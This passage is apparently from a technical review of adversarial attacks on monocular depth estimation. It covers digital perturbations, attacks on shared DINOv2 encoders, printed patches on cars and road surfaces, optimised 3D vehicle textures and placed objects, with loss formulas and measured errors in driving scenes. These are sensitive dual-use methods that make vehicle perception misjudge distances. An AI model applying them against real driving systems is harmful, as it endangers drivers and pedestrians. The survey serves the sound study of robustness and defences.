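*Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation* (2020) covers a wider range of attacks. It divides them into untargeted, targeted and universal attacks. In symbols, a universal attack looks for a single v that maximises

(1/n) Σ error(f(xᵢ + v), dᵢ)

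over n images xᵢ with depths dᵢ, subject to the same bound on each value of v. A further version strengthens the universal attack by optimising it against more than one task at once.

Targeted attacks in the same work changed the estimated distance of objects from about 20 m to 80 m, a much larger shift than a 30% or 45% scaling. This is consistent with the limits that Wong and colleagues found, since moving a single object is a different task from scaling every distance in a scene by the same factor. For a driver, a single car that is about 20 m away but appears at 80 m could matter more than a scene that appears uniformly 10% too far away.

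Universal perturbations also avoid the long computation that makes Wong and colleagues' attack too slow for live video. An attacker can compute one perturbation in advance and then only has to add the same numbers to every frame.

Attacking an unknown network is harder than attacking a known one. Wong and colleagues optimised perturbations on Monodepth, Monodepth2 and PackNet and found that those made for one network did not reproduce the intended scaling on another. Even between Monodepth and Monodepth2, which have similar designs, the perturbations transferred less well as the bound on their size increased, perhaps because larger perturbations are more closely fitted to one network.

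That result concerns attacks that aim for a chosen shift in depth. Causing any large error may be easier, because far more changes to an image produce some error in the depth map than produce a particular one. Wong and colleagues measured distance from the target depth, so an attack that caused a large but unintended error in a second network would have counted as a failure.

A perturbation can work on several networks if the attacker optimises it on all of them. Wong and colleagues optimised one on Monodepth and Monodepth2 together, and at every bound they tested it worked on each network as well as a perturbation made for that network alone. Adding two separately computed perturbations also worked at the smallest bound but was less effective at larger ones. The experiment does not show that joint optimisation works against unknown networks, because the attacker had the weights of both networks,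 and the two had similar architectures and training objectives. Wong and colleagues suggest that it might eventually produce perturbations that work on unknown networks.

An attacker without access to the network's weights has to learn from its outputs. The simplest method is to change one colour value at a time and record how the depth map changes. With 368,640 values and 22 milliseconds per prediction, a single gradient takes about two and a quarter hours, and the attack needs hundreds of them. There are more efficient searches, such as the evolutionary search in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* (2021), which restricts the changes to the texture of one object. It needs neither a substitute network nor information about the training data, and it was effective against two depth networks. Attackers can often get confidence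 scores from a classifier, but a depth map contains none, so the search has to work without them.

Wong and colleagues concluded in 2020 that "we are safe for now", because their attacks neither transferred nor ran in real time. Universal perturbations weaken the argument about time, and the evolutionary search weakens the argument about transfer because it does not rely on it. An attacker still needs access to the image data, and with that access could also replace the whole image or, with control of the computer, change the depth map directly. A perturbation has the advantage that the recorded images look normal to anyone who inspects them later.

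In Wong and colleagues' tests, adversarial training and blurring the image each reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The same optimisation applies to stereo image pairs and to networks that reconstruct a scene from several views.

### Shared image encoders

DINOv2, the public encoder used in many current depth models, turns an image into lists of numbers called features. A smaller network, called a head, computes depth from those features, and other heads can use the same features to label objects or find similar images. An attacker who disrupts the features can therefore affect several tasks without knowing any of the heads.

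Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, attacked DINOv2 in this way. The encoder divides an image into squares of 14 × 14 pixels. In each of its layers, attention weights determine how much the features of one square draw on each of the others. Silva and colleagues compared the weights for the clean image, A, with those for the attacked image, A′, and minimised

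Σ A(r, c) · A′(r, c)

over all pairs of squares r and c in the last layer. For each square r, the weights sum to one. Reducing the products therefore moves attention away from the squares that originally mattered most and towards others. A second version of the attack pushes the features themselves away from their original values, and a third does both.

The table gives the root mean square error in metres on indoor scenes from NYU-v2. No colour value changed by more than 8/255, or about 0.03.

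| Attack | Weights the attacker needs | Small DINOv2 (ViT-S) | Larger DINOv2 (ViT-B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Depth output | Encoder and depth head | 2.60 | 2.74 |
| Attention | Encoder | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Features | Encoder | 1.44 | 1.07 |
| Attention and features | Encoder | 1.46 | 1.34 |

Without the depth head, the attention attack roughly tripled the error. It added 48% as much error as the depth-specific attack on the smaller encoder and 39% as much on the larger one. Silva and colleagues argue that attention is the better target because depth estimation depends on spatial relations between parts of the image. The results on the larger encoder support this, but on the smaller one the two attacks differed by only 0.06 m.

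Segmentation degraded even more. On the smaller encoder, the attention attack reduced the overlap between predicted and correct regions from 0.420 to 0.008, slightly below the 0.010 that an attack designed for segmentation achieved. Silva and colleagues measured depth and segmentation on different sets of images, so they did not show both failures on the same photograph, though the attack uses nothing specific to either task.

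Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, did compare two tasks on a common dataset. They subtracted the average feature vector μ, computed from a set of training images, and then minimised the cosine similarity between attacked and clean features:

cos(z′ − μ, z − μ).

Pulfer and colleagues attacked the features that DINOv2 computes for individual squares of an image, which reduced its classification accuracy from 96.3% to 0.1% and its segmentation score from 81.4 to 11.6. An attack designed for segmentation lowered the segmentation score slightly further, to 9.2, but left classification accuracy at 40.6%. Ordinary JPEG compression, by contrast, barely affected either result. Pulfer and colleagues did not measure depth, so the evidence that such attacks affect depth estimation comes from Silva and colleagues.

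These attacks require the encoder's weights, which anyone can download for DINOv2, and permission to edit the image data. They do not require the correct depth or the head. The attacker must know which encoder the system uses, because a perturbation made for one encoder transfers unreliably to another. Pulfer and colleagues tested 18 encoders and found only occasional transfer, more often between different sizes of the same encoder.

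Pulfer and colleagues made perturbations on an encoder called iBOT and tested them on DINOv2, with changes about two and a half times as large as in their main tests. Ordinary PGD left DINOv2 with a classification accuracy of 85.5%, but a method that applies random transformations to the image during the optimisation reduced it to 39.2%. An attacker who does not know the encoder can therefore sometimes succeed, but the change to the image is more visible.

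Retraining all of an encoder's weights protects it much more than adapting it with LoRA, a common method that adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Pulfer and colleagues found that a perturbation computed on the public DINOv2 reduced a LoRA-adapted version to 10.4% classification accuracy, while a fully retrained version kept 92.4% under the same attack. If depth estimation behaves like classification, a depth model with a frozen encoder is also vulnerable to perturbations computed on the public encoder, while one whose encoder was fully retrained largely resists them. That protection disappears if the depth model's own weights are public, because the attacker can then compute the perturbation on the complete model.

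Recent tests of defences mostly use a frozen encoder. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) attacks DINOv2 with a linear depth head on 648 indoor images, using ten PGD steps to increase the depth error. *Beyond Classification* (2025) applies PGD and two other attacks to three sizes of DINOv2. *Dithering Defense* (2026) also evaluates DINOv2 on depth and other tasks, and notes that adversarially training an encoder inside a larger vision-language model would mean retraining the whole model. All three papers test DINOv2 and measure depth on the same indoor dataset, so they provide little direct evidence about complete metric models such as MoGe-3 or UniDepthV2, or about driving scenes.

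## Printed patches on vehicles and roads

An attacker who places a printed pattern in the scene does not need access to the image data, but cannot control the exact pixels. The colour values that reach the depth network depend on the viewpoint, the light and the camera, all of which vary from frame to frame. A patch 0.6 m wide on the back of a car, filmed with a focal length of 720 pixels, spans about 62 pixels at 7 m but only 12 at 35 m. At 35 m, each pixel covers about 5 cm, so finer details blur together. Printers also cannot reproduce every colour, shadows darken the print, and the camera adds noise.

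Changes as faint as those in a digital attack would rarely survive all this. A printed pattern can be much stronger because a sticker or road marking does not have to be invisible, although it covers only a small part of the image. Mathew, Patra and Mathew (2020), in *Monocular Depth Estimators*, optimised square patches covering about 0.5% to 2% of a KITTI image. They randomly rotated and rescaled the patches while optimising them, so that the effect would not depend on one orientation or size. An attacker who intends to print the patch has to simulate more kinds of variation.

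### Optimisation over many simulated views

Yamanaka and colleagues set out the calculation in a form that later patch attacks largely follow. Let P be the patch, I a street photograph, T a random transformation and F the depth network. The attacker looks for the patch that minimises

E[ Σ |dₜ − F(I ⊕ T(P))| ] + α · N(P) + β · V(P).

The first part is the depth term. The symbol ⊕ means pasting the transformed patch over part of the photograph, dₜ is the distance the attacker wants the network to predict, and the sum covers the pixels under the patch. E is the average over many photographs and transformations. At each step the program samples new photographs and transformations, runs the network and computes the gradient with respect to the patch's colours. Yamanaka and colleagues rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees, shifted its corners to imitate oblique views, and varied its size, brightness,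 contrast and noise.

Expectation over transformation optimises a printed pattern to lower the average loss across a range of simulated conditions, such as viewing angles. A pattern that works from only one angle does little to lower this average, so the method favours patterns that work across the range. These patterns may not work in conditions outside that range.

N(P) is the printability term. For each patch pixel p, it measures the distance to the nearest colour c that a printer can reproduce:

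N(P) = Σ min ‖p − c‖.

V(P) adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels. A low value means a smooth pattern, which a camera can record with less distortion. Both terms exclude some patterns that would work better in simulation, but the remaining patterns are more likely to work once printed. Attackers who want a less conspicuous patch add an appearance term, which penalises differences from something ordinary such as rust or a painted road marking.

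The simulated scenes also need correct perspective. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches*, pasted photographs of a car into KITTI scenes and calculated the car's vertical position from its apparent size, so that its size and ground contact point matched the same distance. In simulated tests at 7 to 35 m, applying random transformations during optimisation increased the attack's effect by about 41%.

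### From the patch to the whole object

Yamanaka and colleagues designed patches to make depth networks predict distances of 3 m or 150 m. They attacked two networks trained on KITTI, one published by Guo and others in 2018 and a more complex one by Lee and others in 2019. On Guo's network, both digital and printed patches shifted the predicted depth towards the chosen distance. The effect on Lee's network was weaker. A printed patch meant to appear 150 m away had almost no effect near the bottom of the image but worked better near the top. This fits the tendency of depth networks to predict short distances low in the image.

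A patch optimised only for Lee's network had little effect on Guo's, while a similar-looking patch optimised for both networks worked. This comparison serves as a partial control, showing that a colourful print alone does not explain the error. Yamanaka and colleagues present these results as example images and do not give an average error.

The errors stayed close to the patch for two reasons. The depth term counted only pixels under the patch, so the optimisation did not reward changes to the rest of an object. Guo's network also had limited sensitivity beyond that area. Yamanaka and colleagues calculated which predicted depths would respond to changes under the patch, and this region closely matched the one the attacks altered.

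Cheng and colleagues extended the depth term to the whole target object. They minimised the average of 1/D² over its pixels, where D is the predicted depth, to make the object appear as far away as possible. They also searched for the most effective place for the patch. An ordinary mask is either 0 or 1 at each pixel, which gives no gradient for moving its edges, so they used a soft version. Along the vertical axis, with edges at t and b, it is

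m(i) = ½ [1 − tanh(i − t) · tanh(i − b)].

The mask is close to 1 between the edges and close to 0 outside them, and it changes smoothly across each edge. The optimisation could then shrink a large patch towards the most sensitive region until it reached a chosen size.

The table gives the mean depth error in metres over 100 KITTI scenes for objects 7 m away. Cheng and colleagues chose 7 m because it is the braking distance at 25 mph. They divided each object into equal regions and gave the patch the area of one region, which was a ninth of the vehicle's rear, a sixth of the barrier and a third of the pedestrian.

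| Object | Monodepth2 | Depth Hints | ManyDepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 16.84 | 15.23 | 6.31 |
| Traffic barrier | 8.26 | 4.54 | 3.57 |
| Pedestrian | 14.06 | 13.17 | 10.15 |

On Monodepth2, the error ranged from 3.23 m to 14.95 m depending on which of the vehicle's nine regions held the patch. But the wider depth term increased the error more than the search did. In the best fixed region, that term raised the error from 8.47 m to 14.95 m, and the search then added less than 2 m. With a depth term limited to the patch, the search reduced the error to 6.38 m.

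*APARATE* generalised the patch from one photographed object to a class of objects. An object detector found the cars or pedestrians in each KITTI training image, and the program pasted the patch onto them at their various sizes and distances. The loss squared the error under the patch but not the error on the rest of the object. For an error e between 0 and 1, the squared term has a gradient of 2e and the unsquared term has a gradient of 1, so once the error under the patch falls below 0.5, a pixel there influences the next step less than a pixel elsewhere on the object.

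On Monodepth2, the average change was 0.55 for close objects and 0.23 for far ones, and it affected 99% and 87% of their areas, respectively. These are differences in normalised inverse depth, so a change of 0.55 is not a 55% change in distance. *APARATE* nevertheless treats it as one and concludes that a car at 20 m could appear more than 31 m away. Its abstract also reports a mean error above 14 m, but none of its tables is in metres. The smaller change for far objects does not necessarily mean a weaker attack, because a normalised value of 0.25 can fall by at most 0.25, even if the object vanishes into the background.

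*Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* uses a squared error under the patch and an exponential error on the rest of the car. Since eˣ always rises faster than x², the optimisation gives more weight to the pixels outside the patch. With a patch one ninth the size of the car, the mean error on Monodepth2 was 19.18 m ("18 meters" in the abstract). A car that the network placed at 6.77 m without the patch would therefore appear about 26 m away with it.

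A re-creation of *APARATE* reached 16.68 m in the same test, compared with 7.19 m for Cheng and colleagues' method and 1.45 m for Yamanaka and colleagues' patch. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Yamanaka and colleagues had optimised their published patches for other networks, so the 1.45 m measures transfer to Monodepth2. Cheng and colleagues' method also had to produce a natural-looking pattern.

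Changing the patch's shape made little difference when the goal was to move the car farther away. Rectangles and irregular quadrilaterals both caused errors of 19.18 m, and circles 19.27 m. A rectangle with no optimisation of its shape or position caused an error of 16.53 m. For the harder goal of giving the car the depth of its background, quadrilaterals and circles reached about 11.7 m and rectangles 9.54 m. The treatment of pixels outside the patch mattered more than shape. Using only the exponential part of the loss gave 17.72 m, and using only the squared part gave 7.34 m. Shifting a car sideways in the depth map was difficult with any patch.

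### Disguise and its cost

Cheng and colleagues used style transfer, a technique that gives one image the visual texture of another, to make the patch resemble rust or dirt. The weight λ controls how closely the patch must match that texture. The table shows Monodepth2 results from Cheng and colleagues' supplement, with the patch in a fixed place. Structural similarity is a standard measure of how alike two images look, and identical images score 1.

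| λ | Mean depth error (m) | Structural similarity to the style image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.09 | 0.108 |
| 1 | 7.69 | 0.575 |
| 10 | 1.44 | 0.924 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.993 |

The patches that looked most like ordinary rust had little effect. The patch in the last row contains almost no adversarial pattern, so it serves as a near-control. The small error it caused suggests that an ordinary rusty sticker would have little effect on Monodepth2. The main experiments used λ = 1 as a compromise between looking like rust and causing depth errors.

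A patch can also be disguised as a poster or painting, where people expect to see a picture. In *SAAM*, Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) started from a natural image and limited how much each colour value could change. They tested indoor scenes from NYU-v2 with patches covering 0.7% to 5% of the image. An untargeted patch covering 1% of the image changed the predicted depth by 0.58 on DiverseDepth, 0.56 on Monodepth2, 0.44 on GLPDepth and 0.42 on MIMDepth. They describe these values as percentages. The patch had a structural similarity of 0.91 to the natural image.

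Guesmi and colleagues averaged the error only over pixels under the patch, so their figure of nearly 100% for the affected region means nearly all of the patch, whereas the 99% in *APARATE* refers to the target object. Guesmi and colleagues also give the limit on colour changes as 0.3 in one place and 0.03 in another. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the first would allow conspicuous changes and the second only faint ones, so it is hard to judge how well the patch would be disguised from a person nearby.

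### Road patches that change the depth of other objects

A patch on a car stops being a threat when the car drives away, and it does nothing to the next pedestrian who crosses the road. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Road Markings*, put the patch on the road instead, between the camera and whatever might stand ahead. They chose this location after calculating how strongly the predicted depth of an object responded to each pixel in the image:

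S = ⅓ Σ |∂ mean(F_M(x)) / ∂x|.

Here F_M(x) is the predicted depth within the object's area, and the sum covers a pixel's red, green and blue values. In all eight models examined, the prediction was highly sensitive to the road near the object, even for some areas that were not touching the road.

Road pixels can strongly affect an object's estimated distance because they contain geometric cues. A network that uses the ground contact point has to identify where the object ends and the road begins, and the surrounding road helps to show how far away that point is. For example, with a focal length of 720 pixels, a lane 3.5 m wide spans 210 pixels at 12 m and 84 pixels at 30 m. A pattern on the road can disrupt the features that the network computes from these cues, and so change the estimated distance of the object.

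Liu and colleagues likewise attribute the effect to perspective and to the lane's width as a reference for size. Their gradient maps show which pixels influence the prediction, but not which property of those pixels the network uses. Still, the explanation is consistent with van Dijk and de Croon's finding that MonoDepth relies on the point where an object touches the ground.

During optimisation, the program pasted various cars, pedestrians and roadblocks just beyond the patch. The loss increased the obstacle's predicted depth and gave double weight to pixels whose depth had changed less than average, so that the whole obstacle shifted together. Other loss terms made the patch look like an ordinary road marking and kept the predicted depth of the road under the patch nearly unchanged. A successful attack therefore produces a physically impossible depth map, with the obstacle far behind the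 piece of road it stands on.

In the simulated tests, the obstacle was about 12 m away, the stopping distance at 50 km/h. The patch was as wide as the lane and about 4.5 m long, far larger than a patch on the back of a car. The table shows the average relative shift (the change in predicted depth divided by the original prediction) and the share of obstacle pixels whose predicted depth rose by more than 14%.

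| Model | Relative shift | Share of obstacle affected |
|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 2.49 | 98% |
| Depth Hints | 1.12 | 94% |
| ManyDepth | 0.92 | 94% |
| AdaBins | 1.83 | 99.9% |
| MiDaS | 0.31 | 83% |
| GLPN | 0.40 | 84% |
| Depth Anything | 0.50 | 97% |
| DPT | 4.49 | 99.9% |

The mean shift was 1.507, but DPT accounts for much of it, and the median was about 1.0. DPT here appears to be a DINOv2 encoder with a DPT depth decoder, since Liu and colleagues cite the DINOv2 paper for it. If so, the most vulnerable model tested used the same family of encoders as many current depth models.

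Liu and colleagues interpret the mean as moving an obstacle from 12 m to 30 m. That conversion is valid only if the model's output is proportional to distance, but they describe all eight models as producing relative depth, in which an unknown offset can change the ratio. For example, an increase from 12 to 30 units is 1.5 times the original value, but if 12 is added to every prediction, the same increase goes from 24 to 42 and is 0.75 times the original value. The results show that the obstacles appeared farther away, but not by how many metres.

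A patch optimised for one type of obstacle usually affected the others too. On Monodepth2, a patch optimised with pedestrians shifted cars by 1.31, compared with 2.44 for one optimised with cars. The exception was GLPN, where the pedestrian patch shifted pedestrians by 1.19 but cars by only 0.06 and roadblocks not at all. Liu and colleagues also compared their road patch with Cheng and colleagues' object-mounted patch in scenes with three pedestrians. The road patch caused a shift of 2.42, compared with 0.14 for the object-mounted patch, which has little effect on people who are not wearing it.

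### From simulation to print

Three of these attacks have numerical results for printed patches. The first two rows give mean depth errors in metres, and the last row gives the relative shift.

| Work | Printed test | Simulated result | Printed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Real car followed at 7–10 m | 16.84 m | 7.77 m |
| *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* | Real car 7 m from the camera | 19.18 m | Over 7 m |
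| Liu and colleagues | Model car and printed road at 1:50 scale | 1.87 | 1.09 |

The printed results are lower in every row, but the simulated and printed tests differed in more than the printing. In their supplement, Cheng and colleagues report a simulated error of only 7.69 m for the default amount of disguise, almost the same as the printed result. Printing therefore either halved the effect or made almost no difference, depending on which simulation serves as the baseline. The tests also used different reference depths. In simulation, the researchers compared the prediction with that for an unpatched car, while on the road they compared it with the true distance, calculated from the car's known height and its height in the image.

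Cheng and colleagues ran the most thorough test of a printed patch. They put it on a BMW X1, followed the car with a phone camera and drove three routes, once without the patch and once with it. Monodepth2's mean error rose from 0.64 m over 1,291 frames without the patch to 7.77 m over 1,278 frames with it. A 3D object detector using the predicted depth found the car in 90.7% of frames without the patch and 5.2% with it. The patched drives included turns, shadows and different directions of sunlight, but there was no drive with a harmless sticker of the same size. The simulated near-control suggests that such a sticker would have little effect, but a road test would be stronger evidence.

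The shape-varying patches worked in scenes with one car and with several. Strong light washed out the pattern, and rain, snow or poor visibility also reduced the effect. Liu and colleagues attacked Monodepth2 using a scale model with a road 7 cm wide and a car 8.7 cm long, and moved the camera through a range equivalent to 3 m. Their simulated patches still worked when leaves or plastic bags covered parts of them, but the scale-model tests did not include worn asphalt, a wet road or a full-size print under traffic.

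Distance and viewpoint also limit these patches. In Cheng and colleagues' simulations, the error exceeded 3 m at every distance from 7 to 35 m and was larger at close range. A 3 m error is 43% of the distance at 7 m but only 9% at 35 m. They shifted the car sideways by at most 1 m either way, which covers a vehicle following in the same lane but not one approaching from the side. Zheng and colleagues argue that flat patches fail when the viewpoint varies, so they cover the whole vehicle with a texture instead.

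The attacks also depend heavily on knowing the model. Cheng and colleagues' patch for Depth Hints caused an error of 10.03 m on that network and 9.04 m on Monodepth2. Their patch for Monodepth2 caused an error of 12.84 m on that network, but only 1.90 m on Depth Hints and 0.30 m on ManyDepth. Their patches transferred much better between vehicles, causing errors of 5.37 m to 9.66 m on vehicles they were not optimised for. Liu and colleagues found almost no transfer between models, even with three techniques designed to improve it.

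Most of the victim models are old. Monodepth2 and Depth Hints date from 2019, ManyDepth and AdaBins from 2021, and GLPN from 2022. The road-patch test used the original Depth Anything from 2024, which later versions have replaced. Because these patches transfer poorly between models, an attacker would probably have to optimise a new one for a current metric model such as MoGe-3 or UniDepthV2.

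## Textured surfaces and three-dimensional objects

A flat patch looks narrower as the camera moves round to the side. If the camera views the patch at an angle θ from straight on, the patch's width in the image is roughly

w = fW cos θ / Z,

where W is its real width. The 0.6 m patch that spans 62 pixels at 7 m from directly behind the car spans only 31 at 60 degrees and 11 at 80 degrees. Its height hardly changes, so the pattern becomes distorted as well as small. From the front of the car, a patch on the rear is out of sight. Cheng and colleagues' simulated sideways shifts of up to 1 m covered only about 8 degrees at 7 m, so their optimisation did not prepare the patch for such angles.

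*Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* used a flat patch covering a ninth of a car to change the predicted depth of more than 98% of it. Zheng and colleagues also argue that flat patches affect only a small part of a vehicle's depth, which was true of some early patches. The limit on viewing angle is harder to overcome, but an attacker can do so by covering every side of the vehicle and optimising the whole surface at once.

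### From the image back to the surface

A renderer computes an image from a three-dimensional model, its surface texture and a camera position. A differentiable renderer also computes how much each image pixel would change if the texture changed. The attacker can then combine this with the depth network's gradient:

∂ℓ/∂t = Σ (∂ℓ/∂xᵥ)(∂xᵥ/∂t).

Here t is the texture, xᵥ is the image rendered from viewpoint v, ℓ is the attacker's loss, and the sum runs over the viewpoints. The first factor comes from the depth network and the second from the renderer. If an image pixel takes 70% of its colour from one texture pixel and 30% from its neighbour, the renderer passes the gradient back to them in those proportions. A view from the left changes the texture on the left door, and a view from behind changes the boot. The texture on a corner visible from both has to fool the network in both views.

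Changing the model's shape is harder than changing its colours because moving an edge across a pixel can make it jump from the car's colour to the background's, and a jump gives no useful gradient. The renderer therefore has to soften the edge or approximate the gradient.

### A repeating texture for any vehicle

Zheng and colleagues used a differentiable renderer for an attack they called 3D2Fool. Most three-dimensional models come with a map that matches each point on the surface to a point in a flat texture image. These maps differ between vehicles, so a texture made for one car would be scrambled on another. To avoid this, Zheng and colleagues optimised a square of 128 × 128 pixels, called the seed, and repeated it across the whole surface.

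At each step, the program randomly flipped or rotated the seed, tiled it into a 768 × 768 pixel sheet, and cropped a random 512 × 512 pixel piece to cover the car. Any part of the seed could therefore land on any part of the body, which favours patterns that work in any position. The depth term minimised the average of 1/D² over the vehicle, as Cheng and colleagues had done with a patch. Other terms favoured smooth patterns and a set of ten printable colours.

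The training scenes came from CARLA, a driving simulator. Zheng and colleagues placed the camera 3 to 15 m from the car, at any angle around it, and collected 8,400 images from 210 locations. They then added glare, shadows, rain and fog to the rendered car, using depth maps to make the rain and fog realistic. The table gives the mean depth error in metres over four types of simulated vehicle.

| Surface | Monodepth2 | Depth Hints | ManyDepth | RobustDepth |
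|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Random colours | 3.07 | 2.83 | 1.09 | 0.24 |
| *APARATE* pattern | 6.88 | 6.05 | 3.13 | 0.95 |
| 3D2Fool | 12.75 | 10.31 | 6.78 | 2.24 |

The random-colour control shows that unusual paint alone causes some error on Monodepth2, but much less than the optimised texture does. The error is measured relative to an ordinary car, so the row for ordinary paint should be zero. Zheng and colleagues do not explain why it is not.

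The comparison with *APARATE* favours 3D2Fool. Zheng and colleagues re-optimised the *APARATE* patch on their own images but spread it over the whole vehicle, which it was not designed for. They acknowledge that patches used this way did worse than in the original papers, partly because the curved body distorted them.

Monodepth2's predicted depth changed by more than 10 for an average of 49.6% of the vehicle's pixels. In some example images, the car vanishes completely from the depth map, but this average suggests that much of the car remained in many views. For RobustDepth, which was trained on simulated bad weather, the figure was only 3.2%.

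The repeating pattern contributed more than the simulated weather. Without either, Monodepth2's error was 7.67 m. Adding only the simulated weather raised it to 8.15 m, and adding only the repetition raised it to 11.06 m. The simulated weather still made the texture more reliable across conditions. Compared with cloudy conditions, 3D2Fool lost 3.9% of its effect in bright sun and 3.4% in rain, while Yamanaka and colleagues' patch lost 19.1% and 6.7%. Fog increased the effect, but Monodepth2 makes larger errors in fog even without an attack.

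The same seed also worked on other objects. On Monodepth2 it caused errors of 14.11 m on trucks, 15.07 m on buses and 8.37 m on pedestrians, compared with 2.59 m to 3.12 m for random colours.

The effect varied with the viewing angle around the car. The error exceeded 20 m at angles of 60 to 120 degrees and 230 to 300 degrees, which are presumably the two sides, with their large, fairly flat panels. If the test views were spread evenly, the overall average of 12.75 m implies an average error of at most about 9 m at the remaining angles. Zheng and colleagues attribute the weaker effect at those angles to steeply sloping surfaces and the small area of visible texture. The effect also declined with distance, and no test went beyond 15 m.

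The physical test used a 1:24 model of a Tesla Model Y covered in the printed texture, and 300 photographs taken with a phone. Monodepth2's mean error was 10.21 m outdoors and 10.67 m indoors, compared with 1.05 m and 1.22 m for the ordinary model. These errors are at the scale of the full-size scene that the network infers, where a photograph taken from 30 cm corresponds to a real car 7.2 m away. No physical test used random colours, so it is unclear how much of the error came from optimising the texture.

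### Ordinary objects that change the perspective

3D2Fool needs the depth network's gradients and access to the vehicle, but *π-Jack* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) needs neither. It places ordinary objects near a target to change the cues around it, and optimises only the choice of object, its position and its tilt. The attacker must be able to submit images and see the resulting depth maps, and must know the camera's parameters.

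To find the regions of the photograph that affect the target's predicted depth, a program first erases one region at a time, fills it with plausible background, and records how much the prediction changes. It keeps the influential regions where someone could put an object without breaking traffic rules, such as pavements and lawns, and renders objects there with matching light and shadow. The candidates are nine kinds of object, including barrier poles, flags, ladders and clumps of grass, with five versions of each.

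To choose a position and tilt, Zheng, Hu and colleagues used particle swarm optimisation. Each "particle" is one candidate placement p with a velocity u, and at every step the program updates it by

u ← ωu + c₁r₁(p_own − p) + c₂r₂(p_all − p), then p ← p + u.

Here p_own is the best placement that the particle has found, p_all is the best that any particle has found, ω controls how much of the old velocity remains, c₁ and c₂ are constants, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The particles therefore move towards good placements while exploring others. The best placement is the one that causes the largest total change in depth over the target, averaged over five consecutive frames and five lighting conditions. The change can be in either direction, so the attacker cannot choose whether the target will seem nearer or farther.

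After seeing the results, Zheng, Hu and colleagues described two ways the objects work. An object can resemble the target or line up with it, so the network treats the two as connected. For example, a nearby ladder made a distant tree appear almost as close as the ladder. An object can also hide the edges that separate the target from its background. In one real scene, a traffic sign covered the base of a tree, and the tree then appeared farther away. This fits van Dijk and de Croon's experiments, in which the ground contact point was important.

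Simulated objects added to 500 KITTI scenes caused a mean depth error of 14.75 m. The median error was 19.68 m for trees, 16.59 m for buildings, 11.18 m for vehicles and 10.15 m for traffic signs. Shape mattered more than size. Flags and barrier poles caused median errors of 25.77 m and 21.10 m, compared with 10.15 m for the much bulkier garbage bin and 4.21 m for the roadblock.

The high average is partly due to the choice of targets. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Diffusion-based Generation of Adversarial Objects for Real-World Monocular Depth Estimation Attacks*, argue that trees and buildings, which earlier attacks often targeted, have little direct influence on driving decisions. The 11.18 m figure for vehicles is therefore more relevant to road safety, although a building that seems to stand in the road could also matter.

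Placements optimised on Monodepth2 also worked on other networks, causing a depth error only about 2 m smaller on Depth Hints and 3 m smaller on ManyDepth. Cheng and colleagues' patch for Monodepth2 had little effect on either. The placements probably transferred better because all three networks rely on similar perspective cues, whereas a printed pattern exploits details of one network's weights. But the three networks are closely related, so these results are weaker evidence about current models.

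Zheng, Hu and colleagues then set up 200 real scenes at test sites and on closed roads. The mean error was 10.14 m, with a similar ranking of objects and targets. They describe the objects as inconspicuous, and their only measure of this is their own rating of each kind as "good" or "fair". They rated barrier poles, grass and garbage bins good, but rated flags, the most effective object, only fair.

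### Soft shapes and a joint attack on detection

Zhang, Zhou and Yin's *BiTAA* (2025) optimises the shape of an object as well as its colours. It represents a car as a large set of 3D Gaussians, which are coloured ellipsoids that fade out towards their edges. Each has 14 adjustable numbers: three for position, three for size, four for rotation, three for colour and one for opacity. Because the ellipsoids have no hard edges, an image of them changes smoothly as they move or stretch, so the renderer can supply gradients for shape too.

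A set of Gaussians can also be built from photographs of a real object, which is an advantage over the meshes and simulators used to make earlier vehicle textures. *3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation* criticises those meshes and simulators as slow to prepare and different from the real world. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *3DGAA*, had already optimised all 14 numbers, but only to attack object detectors.

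*BiTAA* attacks a detector and a depth network together, using the gradients of both. One part of the loss lowers the detector's highest confidence that the image contains a vehicle. The other controls the change in depth:

(log d − log d₀ − sβ)²,

averaged over the vehicle, where d₀ is the original prediction and d the attacked one. The attacker sets s to +1 for farther or −1 for nearer, and β to the size of the shift. With β = 0.10, the largest value tested, the target is e^0.10 = 1.105 times the original depth, so a car predicted at 20 m should move to 22.1 m, or to 18.1 m with the opposite sign. In simulation, the average shift followed the chosen value closely in both directions.

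This precision matters more than the size of the error, which was small. The absolute relative error rose from 0.1878 to 0.1989, compared with 0.1952 for 3D2Fool in the same test. That measure is poorly suited to an attack that shifts depth in a chosen direction, because moving a car nearer reduces the error if the network had placed it too far away. The attack had a much larger effect on detection, where mean average precision, a standard score, fell from 74.68% to 15.03% according to the results table. The paper's text gives 6.05%, but the table's figure is more plausible because a separate test of the same attack gives 15.35%.

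Zhang and colleagues also attacked one task and measured the effect on the other. Attacking only the detectors raised the depth error by 17.1% on average, while attacking only the depth networks reduced the detection score by 5.6%. They conclude that attacks transfer more strongly from detection to depth. However, the detection objective was more demanding, because it pushed confidence towards zero while the depth loss targeted a shift of at most 10%. This difference could also explain why the detection-only attack raised the depth error more than the joint attack in the main comparison, which raised it by 5.9%.

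Two penalties, meant to keep the car realistic by limiting changes to its shape and colours, made it look only slightly more like the original. On LPIPS, a perceptual measure where 0 means no difference from the original, the attacked car scored 0.540 with both penalties and 0.579 without them.

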